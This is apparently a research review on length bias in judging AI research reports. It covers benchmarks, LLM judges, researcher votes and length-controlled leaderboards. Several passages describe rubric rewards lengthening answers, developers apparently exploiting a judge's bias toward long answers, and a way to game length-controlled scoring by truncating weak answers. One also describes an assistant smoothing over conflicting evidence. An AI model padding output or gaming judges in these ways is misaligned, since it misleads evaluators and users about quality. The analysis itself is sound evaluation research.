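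In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between length and quality. They had 16 models and research systems each write 50 expert-level reports, and an LLM judge scored the 800 reports using a fixed list of 101 items and guidance that experts had written for each task. The linear correlation between word count and average quality was −0.02, and the rank correlation was 0.10. To check whether opposite effects on different tasks were cancelling out, they also computed the linear correlation for each task, and it was between −0.2 and 0.2 for 36 of the 50.

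The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Sharma and colleagues compared one system's reports across different prompts, while Han and colleagues, in their task-level check, compared different systems on the same prompt. Their scoring also differed, with the ResearchRubrics criteria mostly checking whether a report contains specific content and many DEER items rating how well the report does something.

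A near-zero correlation doesn't prove that the judge is unbiased either. If the longer reports in DEER were worse and the judge favored length, the two effects could offset each other. One hint that this might be happening is that models that reasoned without searching the web often scored higher on report quality than full deep research systems. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 6.89 out of 10 for structural coherence without search and 5.89 as a deep research system. Han and colleagues suggest that bringing in many outside sources can make the definition of the problem and the structure of the argument less clear.

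Some of the extra length is repetition. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) had an LLM judge compare pairs of paragraphs from the same report and score each pair from 0 to 4, where 4 means no overlap.

| System | Mean tokens | Freedom from repetition | Comprehensiveness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.15 | 3.65 | 2.93 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.52 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
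| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.71 | 3.16 | 3.07 |

The longest reports were the most repetitive and had the lowest overall quality, although they scored second highest for comprehensiveness. The repetition measure averages over pairs, so having more paragraphs doesn't by itself make a report look more repetitive. The shortest reports weren't the best either. Qwen's reports were the most comprehensive, at a little over half the length of Gemini's.

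These products have changed since 2025, but newer systems show a similar split between coverage and presentation. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that scored 79.8 on ResearchRubrics in September 2026, compared with 74.2 for ChatGPT's deep research product. It scored higher than ChatGPT on the prompts' explicit requirements (87.0 to 83.6) and implicit requirements (79.5 to 70.4), but lower on following instructions (66.3 to 74.5) and communication (60.0 to 64.2).

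In the system described in the same LongCat report, separate agents write each section, the drafts are joined with any overlap intact, and editors then coordinate repeated material and resolve conflicts. Skipping the editors lowered the score by 1.1 points on ResearchRubrics and by less than 0.1 on a second benchmark. The editors may have changed little. But if they removed much of the repetition, doing so barely affected the rubric scores, and training a policy on such scores would do little to discourage repetition.

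### Answers from lawyers and from models

Most of these benchmarks require reports, so the long answers are partly a response to the prompts. Legal research is closer to the case of the two conflicting papers, because a client usually has a specific question and the lawyer has to reach an answer. In one example from *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a haulage company has leased two refrigerated trailers that broke down, and the manufacturer has gone bankrupt. The company wants to know whether it can stop its lease payments and whether the leasing firm is responsible.

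Practising attorneys wrote 413 such questions, each with a model answer and a list of criteria they considered individually necessary and jointly sufficient. Thirteen AI models answered the questions using the same search tools. An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every criterion and all its cited sources checked out.

| | Mean words | Fully correct | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
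| Attorneys' answers | 536 | | |
| GPT-5.5 | about 990 | 40.0% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 2,320 | 38.5% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | about 350 | 12.6% | 68.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest answers, more than four times the length of the attorneys'. Only GPT-5.4-mini wrote less than the attorneys. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of fully correct answers, at 42.9%. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest rate and used fewer than half as many words as Sonnet.

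Drozdov and colleagues read the answers to the five questions they have made public to see what the extra text contained. The models added section headings and set out each issue in a formal sequence of rule, application and conclusion. They worked through every element of a statute, including elements nobody disputed, and recited background law and citation details that the question didn't require. The attorneys stated only the conclusion and the controlling authorities. Five questions is a small sample, but these additions nearly fit the definition of padding, because an answer can be complete without them.

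Among the thirteen models, those that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of about 0.7). Drozdov and colleagues think this reflects capability more than verbosity. GPT-5.5 supports that view, as do the attorneys' answers, which were complete by definition and shorter than those of every strong model. Length may still help a model that is unsure which points matter, because an answer that mentions everything is more likely to include the required ones.

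If so, the strategy works better for earning partial credit than for getting answers fully correct. Sonnet earned slightly more partial credit than GPT-5.5 but was fully correct slightly less often. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but they show how the choice of score can change which model's answers look better. The usual rubric reward is a form of partial credit, so a developer who trained on it would have no reason to prefer GPT-5.5's shorter answers.

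The longer answers also left out important points. Across all models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one criterion in the highest tier of importance, which includes the central legal conclusion. Every model did worse on questions that required reconciling multiple or conflicting authorities. Overall, models were fully correct on 20.4% of those questions and 29.9% of the rest. The researcher's question about two conflicting findings needs the same kind of judgement.

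### Can LLM judges see past the length of a report?

Judges often can't separate a report's logic from its surface. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the logic of research reports, meaning whether a reader can follow the argument and check that the evidence supports the conclusions. In 300 cases they altered a report's surface but kept its logical content the same, for example by making it wordier or changing its formatting, so a judge of logic should have had no preference for the altered version. Lengthening the report swayed the judges most consistently. Changes to structure and to the appearance of evidence also swayed some judges, while changes to how the report qualified its claims had the least effect.

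Zhao and colleagues also damaged the reasoning in reports to test whether judges would detect it. OpenAI's o3 tended to overlook missing links between evidence and conclusion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason tend to fill such gaps themselves. If so, a judge might work out which finding in the researcher's 4,000-word survey holds up, then score the survey as if it had stated this.

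People find these comparisons hard too. Without a rubric, any two of the trained annotators in a study by Zhao and colleagues agreed about 70% of the time on which of two reports had better logic. Agreement rose to 82% when they had a list of specific things to check in each pair of reports.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with expert judgements on texts averaging more than 9,000 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys and fiction. Average accuracy across 32 combinations of judge and instructions was 56%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The best combination reached 67%. These figures slightly understate the judges' ability to tell good from bad, because Chen and colleagues counted refusals and texts too long for the judge as errors. Rubrics raised average accuracy from 55% to 71% on one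 set of research reports, but only from 42% to 48% on another.

One case from Chen and colleagues closely resembles the survey problem. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on software syntax and general methods, with only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max, the judge, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The researchers conclude that the judge scored surface richness as if it were substance.

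That reading is plausible, though one case can't establish it. In their other detailed example, the same judge gave an answer about the wrong technology 8.85, while people gave it 5.37. The gap between judge and human scores is nearly the same in both examples, so part of it may come from the judge scoring everything generously. Judges were also less accurate on longer texts in some of the datasets, but not on fiction or medical reviews.

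### How much of this comes from reward models?

The best evidence that rewards lengthen answers comes from outside deep research. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, training on a rubric reward nearly tripled the length of a model's answers, with the starting model and prompts held fixed. DeepRubric's reward is also based mainly on a rubric, so it could plausibly lengthen reports too. But comparing finished products, as ResearchRubrics does, can't show that a reward made their reports longer.

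Commercial developers disclose little about how they train these systems. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* notes that OpenAI's documentation for its deep research product mentions reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks graded with rubrics. A rubric effect is therefore possible in at least one major product, but estimating its size would require knowing the rubric criteria and whether any of them penalised unnecessary text.

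Product design can make reports long even when the reward doesn't favor length. In one of LongCat's examples, the system turned a question about managing investment portfolios into a plan with 19 subsections, and a separate agent researched and wrote each one. A report built this way will be long even if every agent writes concisely. In LongCat's tests, switching an older model from a single agent to the full workflow also raised its ResearchRubrics score from 60.3 to 71.9. The fourfold difference in length between Gemini's and Perplexity's reports could likewise reflect what each company thinks its customers want.

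Report length also depends on the prompt. In DEER, experts rewrote difficult short-answer exam questions as requests for reports, so a 200-word reply would have failed the task.

Legal Research Bench rules out some of these explanations for its own results. All thirteen models answered the same questions with the same tools, yet their average answer length ranged from about 350 to 2,320 words, so most of the difference must come from the models. A reward model may not be the cause, because models also learn habits by imitating examples. Before any reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues' model was trained on 200 sample research sessions written by GPT-5.1, and it could have learned how long to make its reports from those.

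Models may also write too much because they can't tell what to leave out. Sharma and colleagues found that missed implicit requirements and poor synthesis together made up 45% to 50% of the failures in their test. A model that can't work out what a user needs, or how its findings fit together, might include everything it found even if its reward favoured short reports. Penalising length could make such a model drop the wrong parts.

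Zhao and colleagues note that LLM judges also tend to favour their own output. This could make the problem harder to correct, since a judge that shares the policy's tendencies may not penalise them.

A developer could separate these causes by saving copies of a model throughout training and giving each copy the same questions in the same workflow. If the reports got longer mainly during reinforcement learning, and the added text was the kind the reward model scored highly, the reward would be the likely cause. Outsiders can run this test on open systems, but not on the commercial products that most people use.

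## What do researchers prefer when they compare two syntheses?

Researchers who compare two short syntheses tend to prefer the more informative one. In the largest set of votes available, extra length alone didn't help an answer win, although it did in a much smaller set.

### How SciArena collects votes

The larger set comes from SciArena (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and compare two answers. For each question, the site searches more than 100 million abstracts and 11.7 million full papers and selects the 30 most relevant results. Two randomly chosen models each use these results to write an answer with citations. The researcher can vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both.

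Zhao and colleagues tried to keep formatting from affecting the votes. They told the models to write plain text, and another model then removed any leftover markdown and moved the citations to the ends of clauses or sentences. The instructions did not specify a length.

By January 2026 the site had 47 models and 20,832 votes. For the first phase, Zhao and colleagues recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour of training. All were graduate students, about two thirds of them doctoral. Senior researchers, who need less background, might vote differently.

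The votes are fairly consistent. When a second researcher from a closely related field judged the same pair, the two agreed 82% of the time. Researchers who judged a pair again at least two weeks later made the same choice 94% of the time.

Most of the questions are broad. About a third ask for an explanation of a concept, a quarter ask about the state of the art, and nearly a quarter ask about challenges and limitations. One asks what new trends are emerging in digital philology. Questions like this invite broad answers, and few people on the site seem to ask which of two conflicting findings holds up. The sample answers are only a few paragraphs long. The site doesn't include deep research products, so its users haven't had to choose between a 200-word reply and a 4,000-word survey.

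### Length and citations in three arenas

To estimate how length and citations affect votes, Zhao and colleagues add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and z is how far answer A exceeds answer B on some feature, such as length. The coefficient γ measures how strongly that feature predicts votes after controlling for which models wrote the answers.

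Zhao and colleagues compare their coefficients with those from two sites open to the general public. Users of Chatbot Arena compare chatbots on any topic, and users of Search Arena compare chatbots that search the web.

| Feature | SciArena | Chatbot Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.141 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Number of citations | 0.039 | | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the text | 0.155 | | 0.29 |
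| Citations that don't | −0.154 | | 0.27 |

Studies of this kind usually measure differences in answer length in standard deviations. If two models are equally strong and one writes an answer one standard deviation longer, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 53.5% on SciArena, 56% on Chatbot Arena and 58% on Search Arena.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that SciArena has less length bias and more reliable votes. They may be right, but the comparison is loose. Both SciArena answers draw on the same 30 sources and follow the same instructions, so their lengths probably vary less than on the other sites. If so, one standard deviation in length would be fewer words on SciArena, and the same preference per word would give a smaller coefficient.

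The sites differ more clearly on citations. Zhao and colleagues took 3,000 votes and had OpenAI's o4-mini check whether each citation supported the answer's text. Supporting citations raised an answer's chance of winning, while irrelevant or contradicting ones lowered it by about as much. On Search Arena, relevant and irrelevant citations helped almost equally. Its users apparently reward answers for having citations, which make them look thorough, whether or not the citations support the claims.

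SciArena's voters may have checked the citations, or they may have noticed other faults in answers with bad citations. Either way, the opposite effects of good and bad citations would partly cancel when all citations are counted together, which could explain why the coefficient for citation count is so small.

### Length without extra content

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons in which both answers had citations and one answer won. They estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. They also accounted for differences between the models that wrote the answers, between subjects, and between types of question.

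One of the features is unique content, the share of an answer's content that the other answer doesn't cover. Hou and colleagues estimate it with BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words in context. Another is citation diversity:

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where p_i is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites eight sources once each has a diversity of 3. If it cites each of them twice, the number of citations doubles but the diversity is still 3.

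A rise of one standard deviation in unique content increased an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 percentage points. The same rise in citation diversity increased it by 1.8 points, while more citations lowered it by 3.5 points per standard deviation. Length had no significant effect (−1.2 points, 95% CI −3.4 to 1.0).

With diversity held fixed, an answer gains citations mostly by citing the same sources again. The negative effect therefore seems to reflect a dislike of repeated citations, perhaps because the extra markers make the text harder to read. Researchers still seem to like a wide range of sources.

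The result for length looks inconsistent with SciArena's positive coefficient, which corresponds to a gain of about 3.5 points, well above the top of Hou and colleagues' interval. The most likely explanation is that Zhao and colleagues compared longer answers with shorter ones regardless of content, and longer answers usually say more. The advantage disappeared when Hou and colleagues compared answers of different lengths with similar amounts of unique content. Their sample also excludes ties, rejected pairs and answers without citations, which may account for some of the difference.

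On this evidence, padding doesn't win researchers' votes on SciArena. It did raise scores in the NeurIPS peer-review trial, where each evaluator saw only one version. But unique content isn't necessarily useful. A paragraph on the field's history counts as unique if the other answer doesn't have one. An average effect near zero could also hide a preference for longer answers up to some point and shorter ones beyond it. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a linear relationship and shows correlations, not causes.

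They repeated the analysis on 169 pairs from ResearchQA, the benchmark of scholarly questions. These voters also preferred more diverse citations and fewer citations overall, but the results for length and unique content differed. One standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points, and unique content had no detectable effect. The voters came from a pool of 31 annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain these results.

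Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in the annotators, the procedure and the answers may explain why the results differ. The choice of models seems especially important, because every ResearchQA pair compares GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the analysis doesn't account for which model wrote which answer. If one model usually wrote more and was also better for other reasons, a preference for that model would look like a preference for length. SciArena compares many pairs of models, which makes this error less likely. Still, the ResearchQA result is a reason not to assume that researchers are indifferent to length in every setting.

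### LLM judges on the same pairs

Hou and colleagues also had four open models compare the answers in each SciArena pair, shown in both orders. Only Skywork-Critic was trained specifically to judge answers. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when a feature rises by one standard deviation. Figures in parentheses aren't statistically significant.

| Feature | Researchers | Llama 3.3-70B | Gemma 3-27B | Qwen3-30B | Skywork-Critic-70B |
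|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | (−1.2) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | (0.0) |
| Unique content | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | (+1.4) | (−0.4) | −12.8 |

Three of the four judges strongly preferred longer answers, even with unique content held fixed. Longer answers may contain content that BERTScore doesn't measure, but the same limitation applies to the analysis of the researchers' votes, and the researchers showed no such preference. A developer who used one of these three judges to label SciArena pairs would therefore add a length bias that the researchers' votes don't have.

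When Hou and colleagues added an instruction to ignore length to the prompt, at most 3% of any judge's verdicts changed. Even if all of those changes had favored the shorter answer, they would have been too few to remove an effect of this size. Asking the judges to reason step by step changed more verdicts, up to 16% for Gemma.

Skywork-Critic didn't favour longer syntheses, but it penalised repeated citations far more than the researchers did. A policy trained on its judgments might learn to cite each source once and leave later claims without a citation, which would make the text harder to check.

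The human voters could also look at the sources, while the judges saw only the answers. On ResearchQA, people penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, but none of the judges clearly did. When Hou and colleagues put wrong years in the reference lists or shuffled the words in the titles, the judges became 6 to 20 points less likely to choose the answer. Attaching each web address to the wrong title, which would mislead a reader who followed the link, reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points.

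Zhao and colleagues tested judges more directly with SciArena-Eval, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers for which a researcher had chosen a winner. The judge has to pick the same answer, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. OpenAI's o3 did best, at 65.1%. GPT-5 scored 63.2% at its higher reasoning setting, and some judges scored below 58%. Researchers agree with each other only about 82% of the time, so a perfect score isn't realistic, but even o3 falls well short of that rate.

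These judges are all old models now. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges from 2026 penalised padding in mathematics and science answers, so newer models might judge syntheses better too. But they might also penalise extra length that researchers don't mind.

### When researchers want more

Some researchers complain that answers are too thin. Zhao and colleagues examined 100 SciArena comparisons in which the voter had rejected both answers or a top model had lost, and sorted the faults into five types. One is "lack of detail", where an answer gives only the main points and leaves out mechanisms, context or examples. In their example, someone asked which literary devices symbolise technological progress in cyberpunk fiction, and the answer relied on a single character from William Gibson's work.

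Another type is failure to answer the question. One researcher asked how precision nutrition is changing research on poultry feed. The answer described the benefits of precision nutrition and the technology behind it, but not how the research had changed. More detail of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Zhao and colleagues don't report how common each fault was, so we can't tell whether voters more often saw answers with too little detail or irrelevant ones.

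Zhao and colleagues also looked at 200 comparisons involving o3, the top-ranked model, and found that its strengths included fuller explanations of the cited papers and broader coverage. One of their examples shows how hard it can be to distinguish coverage from apparent thoroughness. The question was which open-source tools are most widely used to forecast load in cloud systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer described a few tools, after a warning that widely adopted ones are rarely named in the literature. o3's answer listed more tools and presented them as the most commonly adopted set. Zhao and colleagues credit o3 with covering more work over a longer period. But if the warning in Gemini's answer was right, o3's conclusion went beyond the evidence, which made its more complete answer less reliable than Gemini's.

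In a small user study, four researchers each spent an hour with SciArena and an hour with each of several commercial products. They found that the longer deep research reports sometimes contained more useful information for exploratory questions, but that SciArena's shorter answers were about as good for well-defined ones. An environmental scientist found deep research too lengthy for simple queries, and an economist complained that it "sometimes overexplains" when two or three key papers would do. Zhao and colleagues ran the study on their own platform, and four people can't represent researchers in general. Still, the comments suggest that the same person may want a long report for one question and a short answer for another.

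Feedback from a much larger group of users is also mixed. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool that writes cited reports averaging 2,400 words. In nine weeks, users asked it 30,200 questions, and 85% of their 2,433 ratings were positive. Among 383 neutral or negative written comments, requests for more detail were the most common. Other users had the opposite complaint, including one who wrote that the report had a lot of general information but "nothing here actually addresses the central question I asked".

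People who comment aren't a random sample. "More detail" can also mean more depth on one point instead of more topics, so a reader could want both more detail and a shorter report.

Singh and colleagues changed their tool so that reports always open with an introduction, because more than 30% of the rubrics in the benchmark they used required background information, even though the question might not. The rubrics therefore led to longer reports through a design decision, without any reinforcement learning, and readers who only wanted an answer got an introduction as well.

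On another voting site, the similarly named ScienceArena, more citations did seem to win votes. According to *OmniScientist* (2025), which introduces the site, doctoral students and faculty consistently preferred literature reviews with more citations, even when the reviews discussed each source only briefly. Reviews that cited fewer works but interpreted them in more depth often lost. The paper attributes this to a bias towards apparent comprehensiveness.

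*OmniScientist* seems to contradict SciArena, but it gives examples instead of coefficients and doesn't separate the number of citations from the number of different sources. In one example, the losing review had just five citations. A voter could reasonably think that too few, since a literature review is partly meant to find the relevant papers.

The same site also compares AI-written peer reviews. Voters there preferred concise reviews that concentrated on a paper's main strengths and weaknesses to those that buried them among minor comments. In one case, the less popular review ran to more than 7,000 words, over four times the length of the other. Voters on the site liked extra citations, but they didn't want everything covered when the task was to reach a judgement. The question about two conflicting papers is closer to that task than to a literature review.

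### What experts changed in an AI draft

In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) followed 13 climate scientists as they turned an AI draft into a finished report, rather than asking for votes. The report assessed whether the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat northwards, is stable. The draft, written by a Gemini-based assistant, had 3,475 words and 26 references, and the final report had 7,918 words and 67 references.

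These experts wanted more than the draft contained. Much of what they added was evidence it had missed, including data suggesting that the circulation had been more stable than researchers had thought. They also replaced the draft's claim of a scientific consensus that the currents were weakening with a statement that the currents may have weakened, and lowered the stated confidence that human activity was responsible from medium to low. Buck and colleagues observe that the assistant seemed to smooth over conflicts in the evidence to give a unified account.

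In a survey afterwards, four of the 13 said they mostly trusted the assistant to represent uncertainty and conflicting evidence, five trusted it only with heavy checking, and four didn't trust it at all. Buck and colleagues didn't ask about length, but one scientist volunteered that Gemini 2.5 had been "very verbose" and that the successor the team switched to partway through was more concise. The scientists also co-authored the study, and they were writing a formal assessment. They might want far less from a report they only had to read.

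### What votes leave out

A SciArena voter who wasn't an expert on these ocean currents might well have liked the draft's confident claim of consensus. People who knew the evidence noticed the error only when they had to put their names to the text. Voters cast their votes before any such check, so a vote doesn't show whether the researcher later relied on the synthesis, cited a paper because of it or found that it was wrong.

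Some errors are nearly impossible to detect by comparing two SciArena answers. Both models work from the same 30 search results. If the search missed a larger replication that settles the researcher's question, neither answer is likely to mention it, but the voter would still choose a winner.

A vote also combines many qualities in one verdict. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, used human preferences to check a benchmark for scientific reports and found that such comparisons work best for ranking whole systems. They recommend having experts rate a particular quality directly to learn whether a benchmark measures it well, although those ratings are also partly subjective. SciArena's votes are therefore better evidence about which model researchers like than about whether its answers are the right length.

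Records of how people use reports could fill part of the gap. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) presents a public dataset of 258,935 queries and 432,059 clicks and other interactions from Asta, a research tool whose reports show a one-sentence summary of each section until the reader opens it. Such data can help show which sections people open and which citations they follow. A section that almost nobody opens may be padding, although its summary may have given readers all they needed.

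Researchers' use of a synthesis doesn't prove that it is accurate either. Buck and colleagues found that 94% of the sentences in the assistant's draft had a counterpart in the final report, but they counted a sentence as retained if its theme survived, even when the scientists had changed its claim. A more direct test would be to ask SciArena's voters a few months later which claims they had used and whether those claims had held up.

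## How do length-controlled evaluations work, and what do they get wrong?

A length-controlled evaluation estimates how well a model would score if length gave its answers no advantage. Most of these evaluations measure how scores rise with length and subtract that rise. This reduces the advantage of padding, but it also removes credit when longer answers win because they contain something the reader wanted.

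### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

AlpacaEval gives the same instructions to a model and to a fixed baseline, a GPT-4 version from November 2023, and a GPT-4 judge compares the answers. The raw win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to these verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b} \tanh\big(\tfrac{L_m - L_b}{s}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

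Here m is the tested model, b is the baseline and σ is the logistic function. The model term is the difference in general strength between them. In the length term, L_m and L_b are the lengths of the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between those lengths. The tanh function levels off, so the first few hundred extra words count for more than the next few hundred. The instruction term allows for the baseline being better at some tasks than others, and γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x.

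Dubois and colleagues estimate γ_x from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then fit the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change anyone else's score. Finally, they set the length term to zero and recompute the average:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \text{mean}_x\; \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose that on a typical instruction the model term is 0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero. The raw win rate is σ(0.8), or 69%. Without the length term, the controlled win rate is σ(0.2), or 55%. The model still beats the baseline, but its margin over 50% shrinks from 19 points to 5. If the model term were −0.2 and the length term stayed the same, the win rate would drop from 60% to 45%, and the model would lose to the baseline.

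### What the correction improved

To see how easily developers could game the score, Dubois and colleagues prompted six models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. These are the win rates for four of them:

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Controlled, concise | Controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (the baseline version) | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
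| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |

The correction cut the spread of a model's win rates across the prompts, relative to their average, from about 25% to 10%, but the improvement was uneven. After the correction, asking for detail barely raised Mixtral's win rate, while it still raised Claude 2.1's by about 12 points, compared with 15 before. Some length bias may have survived, or the judge may have favored something in the detailed answers other than their length.

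The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on public votes. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, with a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement is likely but not certain. An older GPT-4 version whose answers averaged only 1,140 characters rose 20 places. Open models trained on preferences fell the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

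Controlling for length creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut every weak answer to a few characters and keep the strong answers that are about as long as the baseline's. The model then loses only when its answers are short, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They now penalise large length coefficients, which lowers the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

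### When length carries quality

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a causal mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects how long the answer is, which affects the verdict. They set the length term to zero, which is meant to leave only the model's direct effect. This works if length itself sways the judge, but not if the longer answer won because of what the extra text added.

If a judge prefers the 200-word reply about the two conflicting papers to a bare "the second one" because it gives reasons, the judge is right. But the regression has no term for reasons, so if the model's longer answers tend to win because they explain more, the length coefficient includes the value of the explanations and the controlled score leaves it out.

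"The same length" is also ambiguous here. Someone could lengthen the three-word reply with filler or with the missing reasons, and a reader would react very differently to the two. The regression estimates the result from other instructions where the model's answers were closer to the baseline's length. If a model nearly always writes much less than the baseline, few such instructions exist, and the estimate is mostly extrapolation.

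### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues tried to avoid this adjustment by comparing answers of similar length. For their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one in each length range from 0–200 words to 800–1,000 words. The benchmark compares each tested answer with the reference in the same range.

They then compared the automatic scores with the votes of 25 professionals and researchers in the tech industry who knew about language models. Five of them judged each part of the dataset. The answers came from GPT-4 under three prompts. The last was the "richly detailed" prompt that had raised GPT-4's raw win rate to 70%. All figures are win rates in percent.

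| Prompt | People, usual reference | Raw score | Length-controlled score | People, matched reference | AdapAlpaca score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Richly detailed | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

With the usual reference, the raw score was within about 5 points of the human votes in every row, while the length-controlled score was off by 24, 7 and 17 points. It also ranked the richly detailed answers below the detailed ones, although people preferred the richly detailed ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length after the fact is unreliable.

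Their comparison is a little unfair to the length-controlled score, which is supposed to estimate the result at equal length. The votes on matched references test that better. For GPT-4's answers, the length-controlled score came closer to those votes than the raw score did, missing by about 6, 2 and 10 points, compared with 14, 10 and 11.

The length-controlled score was much further from human judgments on concise answers from two other models. In human comparisons, Llama 3-70B's concise answers had a win rate of 5.7% against the usual reference and 7.2% against one of similar length, but their length-controlled score was 25.7%. For Qwen1.5-72B, the figures were 9.2%, 8.6% and 31.0%. These answers usually lost even to references in the same length range, so length can't have been their main fault, and the correction raised their scores more than the human judgments justified.

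Matching has problems too. References in the shortest range average 146 words, so a 30-word answer is still compared with a much longer one. GPT-4 both wrote the references and judged the answers, so the results could favour its own writing habits. Matching can also hide the value of useful length, because an answer that leaves out the evidence is compared only with references that had little room for it. Votes on unmatched answers come closer to measuring what matters to a researcher choosing between two replies, which is how useful each one is as written.

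### How the leaderboard correlation could still improve

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models. If a correction gave every terse model 20 points too many, the order might barely change, especially when the models differ a lot in ability. Hu and colleagues compared the actual percentages, where an error of 20 points is obvious.

Length also varies for different reasons in the two tests. Models on a leaderboard may write long answers partly because their developers trained them against a judge that favors long answers, and removing that advantage should improve the ranking. Hu and colleagues used the same model throughout and asked it to cover more or less. Longer answers in their test usually contained more information, so removing the effect of length removed more of what people valued.

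The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena does not show that length should have no effect on scores. Chatbot Arena's voters also favour longer answers, but the GPT-4 judge probably favoured them more strongly. If so, reducing the effect of length would improve agreement with the voters even if removing it entirely went too far.

### Style control in public arenas

The group that ran Chatbot Arena introduced a similar correction for human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry regression, the same approach that Zhao and colleagues later used to study SciArena's voters. The length feature is

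$$z = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}\right)$$

Dividing by the total makes the length difference relative. Before normalisation, a 20-token gap gives a value of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The regression also includes the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Unlike AlpacaEval's version, it fits one length coefficient for all models.

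Length had a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of the next strongest feature, lists. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer. Controlling for all four features lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

LMSYS acknowledges that an answer may be both longer and better because it explains its reasoning, and that the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. It proposed randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly. *From Lists to Emojis* found that links and emojis can also improve a model's ranking, so a correction for length alone misses some biases. Correcting for more features doesn't solve the problem, because a link may lead to a source the reader needs,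 and the correction would remove the credit for that too.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still uses style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* listed the style-controlled ranking as the text leaderboard's default view in October 2026. Scale AI runs a rival arena that controls for length, formatting and loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

Search Arena, the leaderboard closest to research writing, is an exception. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default there, because style affected votes differently in search than in chat. Users have to select the style-controlled ranking if they want it, and the changelog, which runs to late October 2026, doesn't mention a return to style control as the default.

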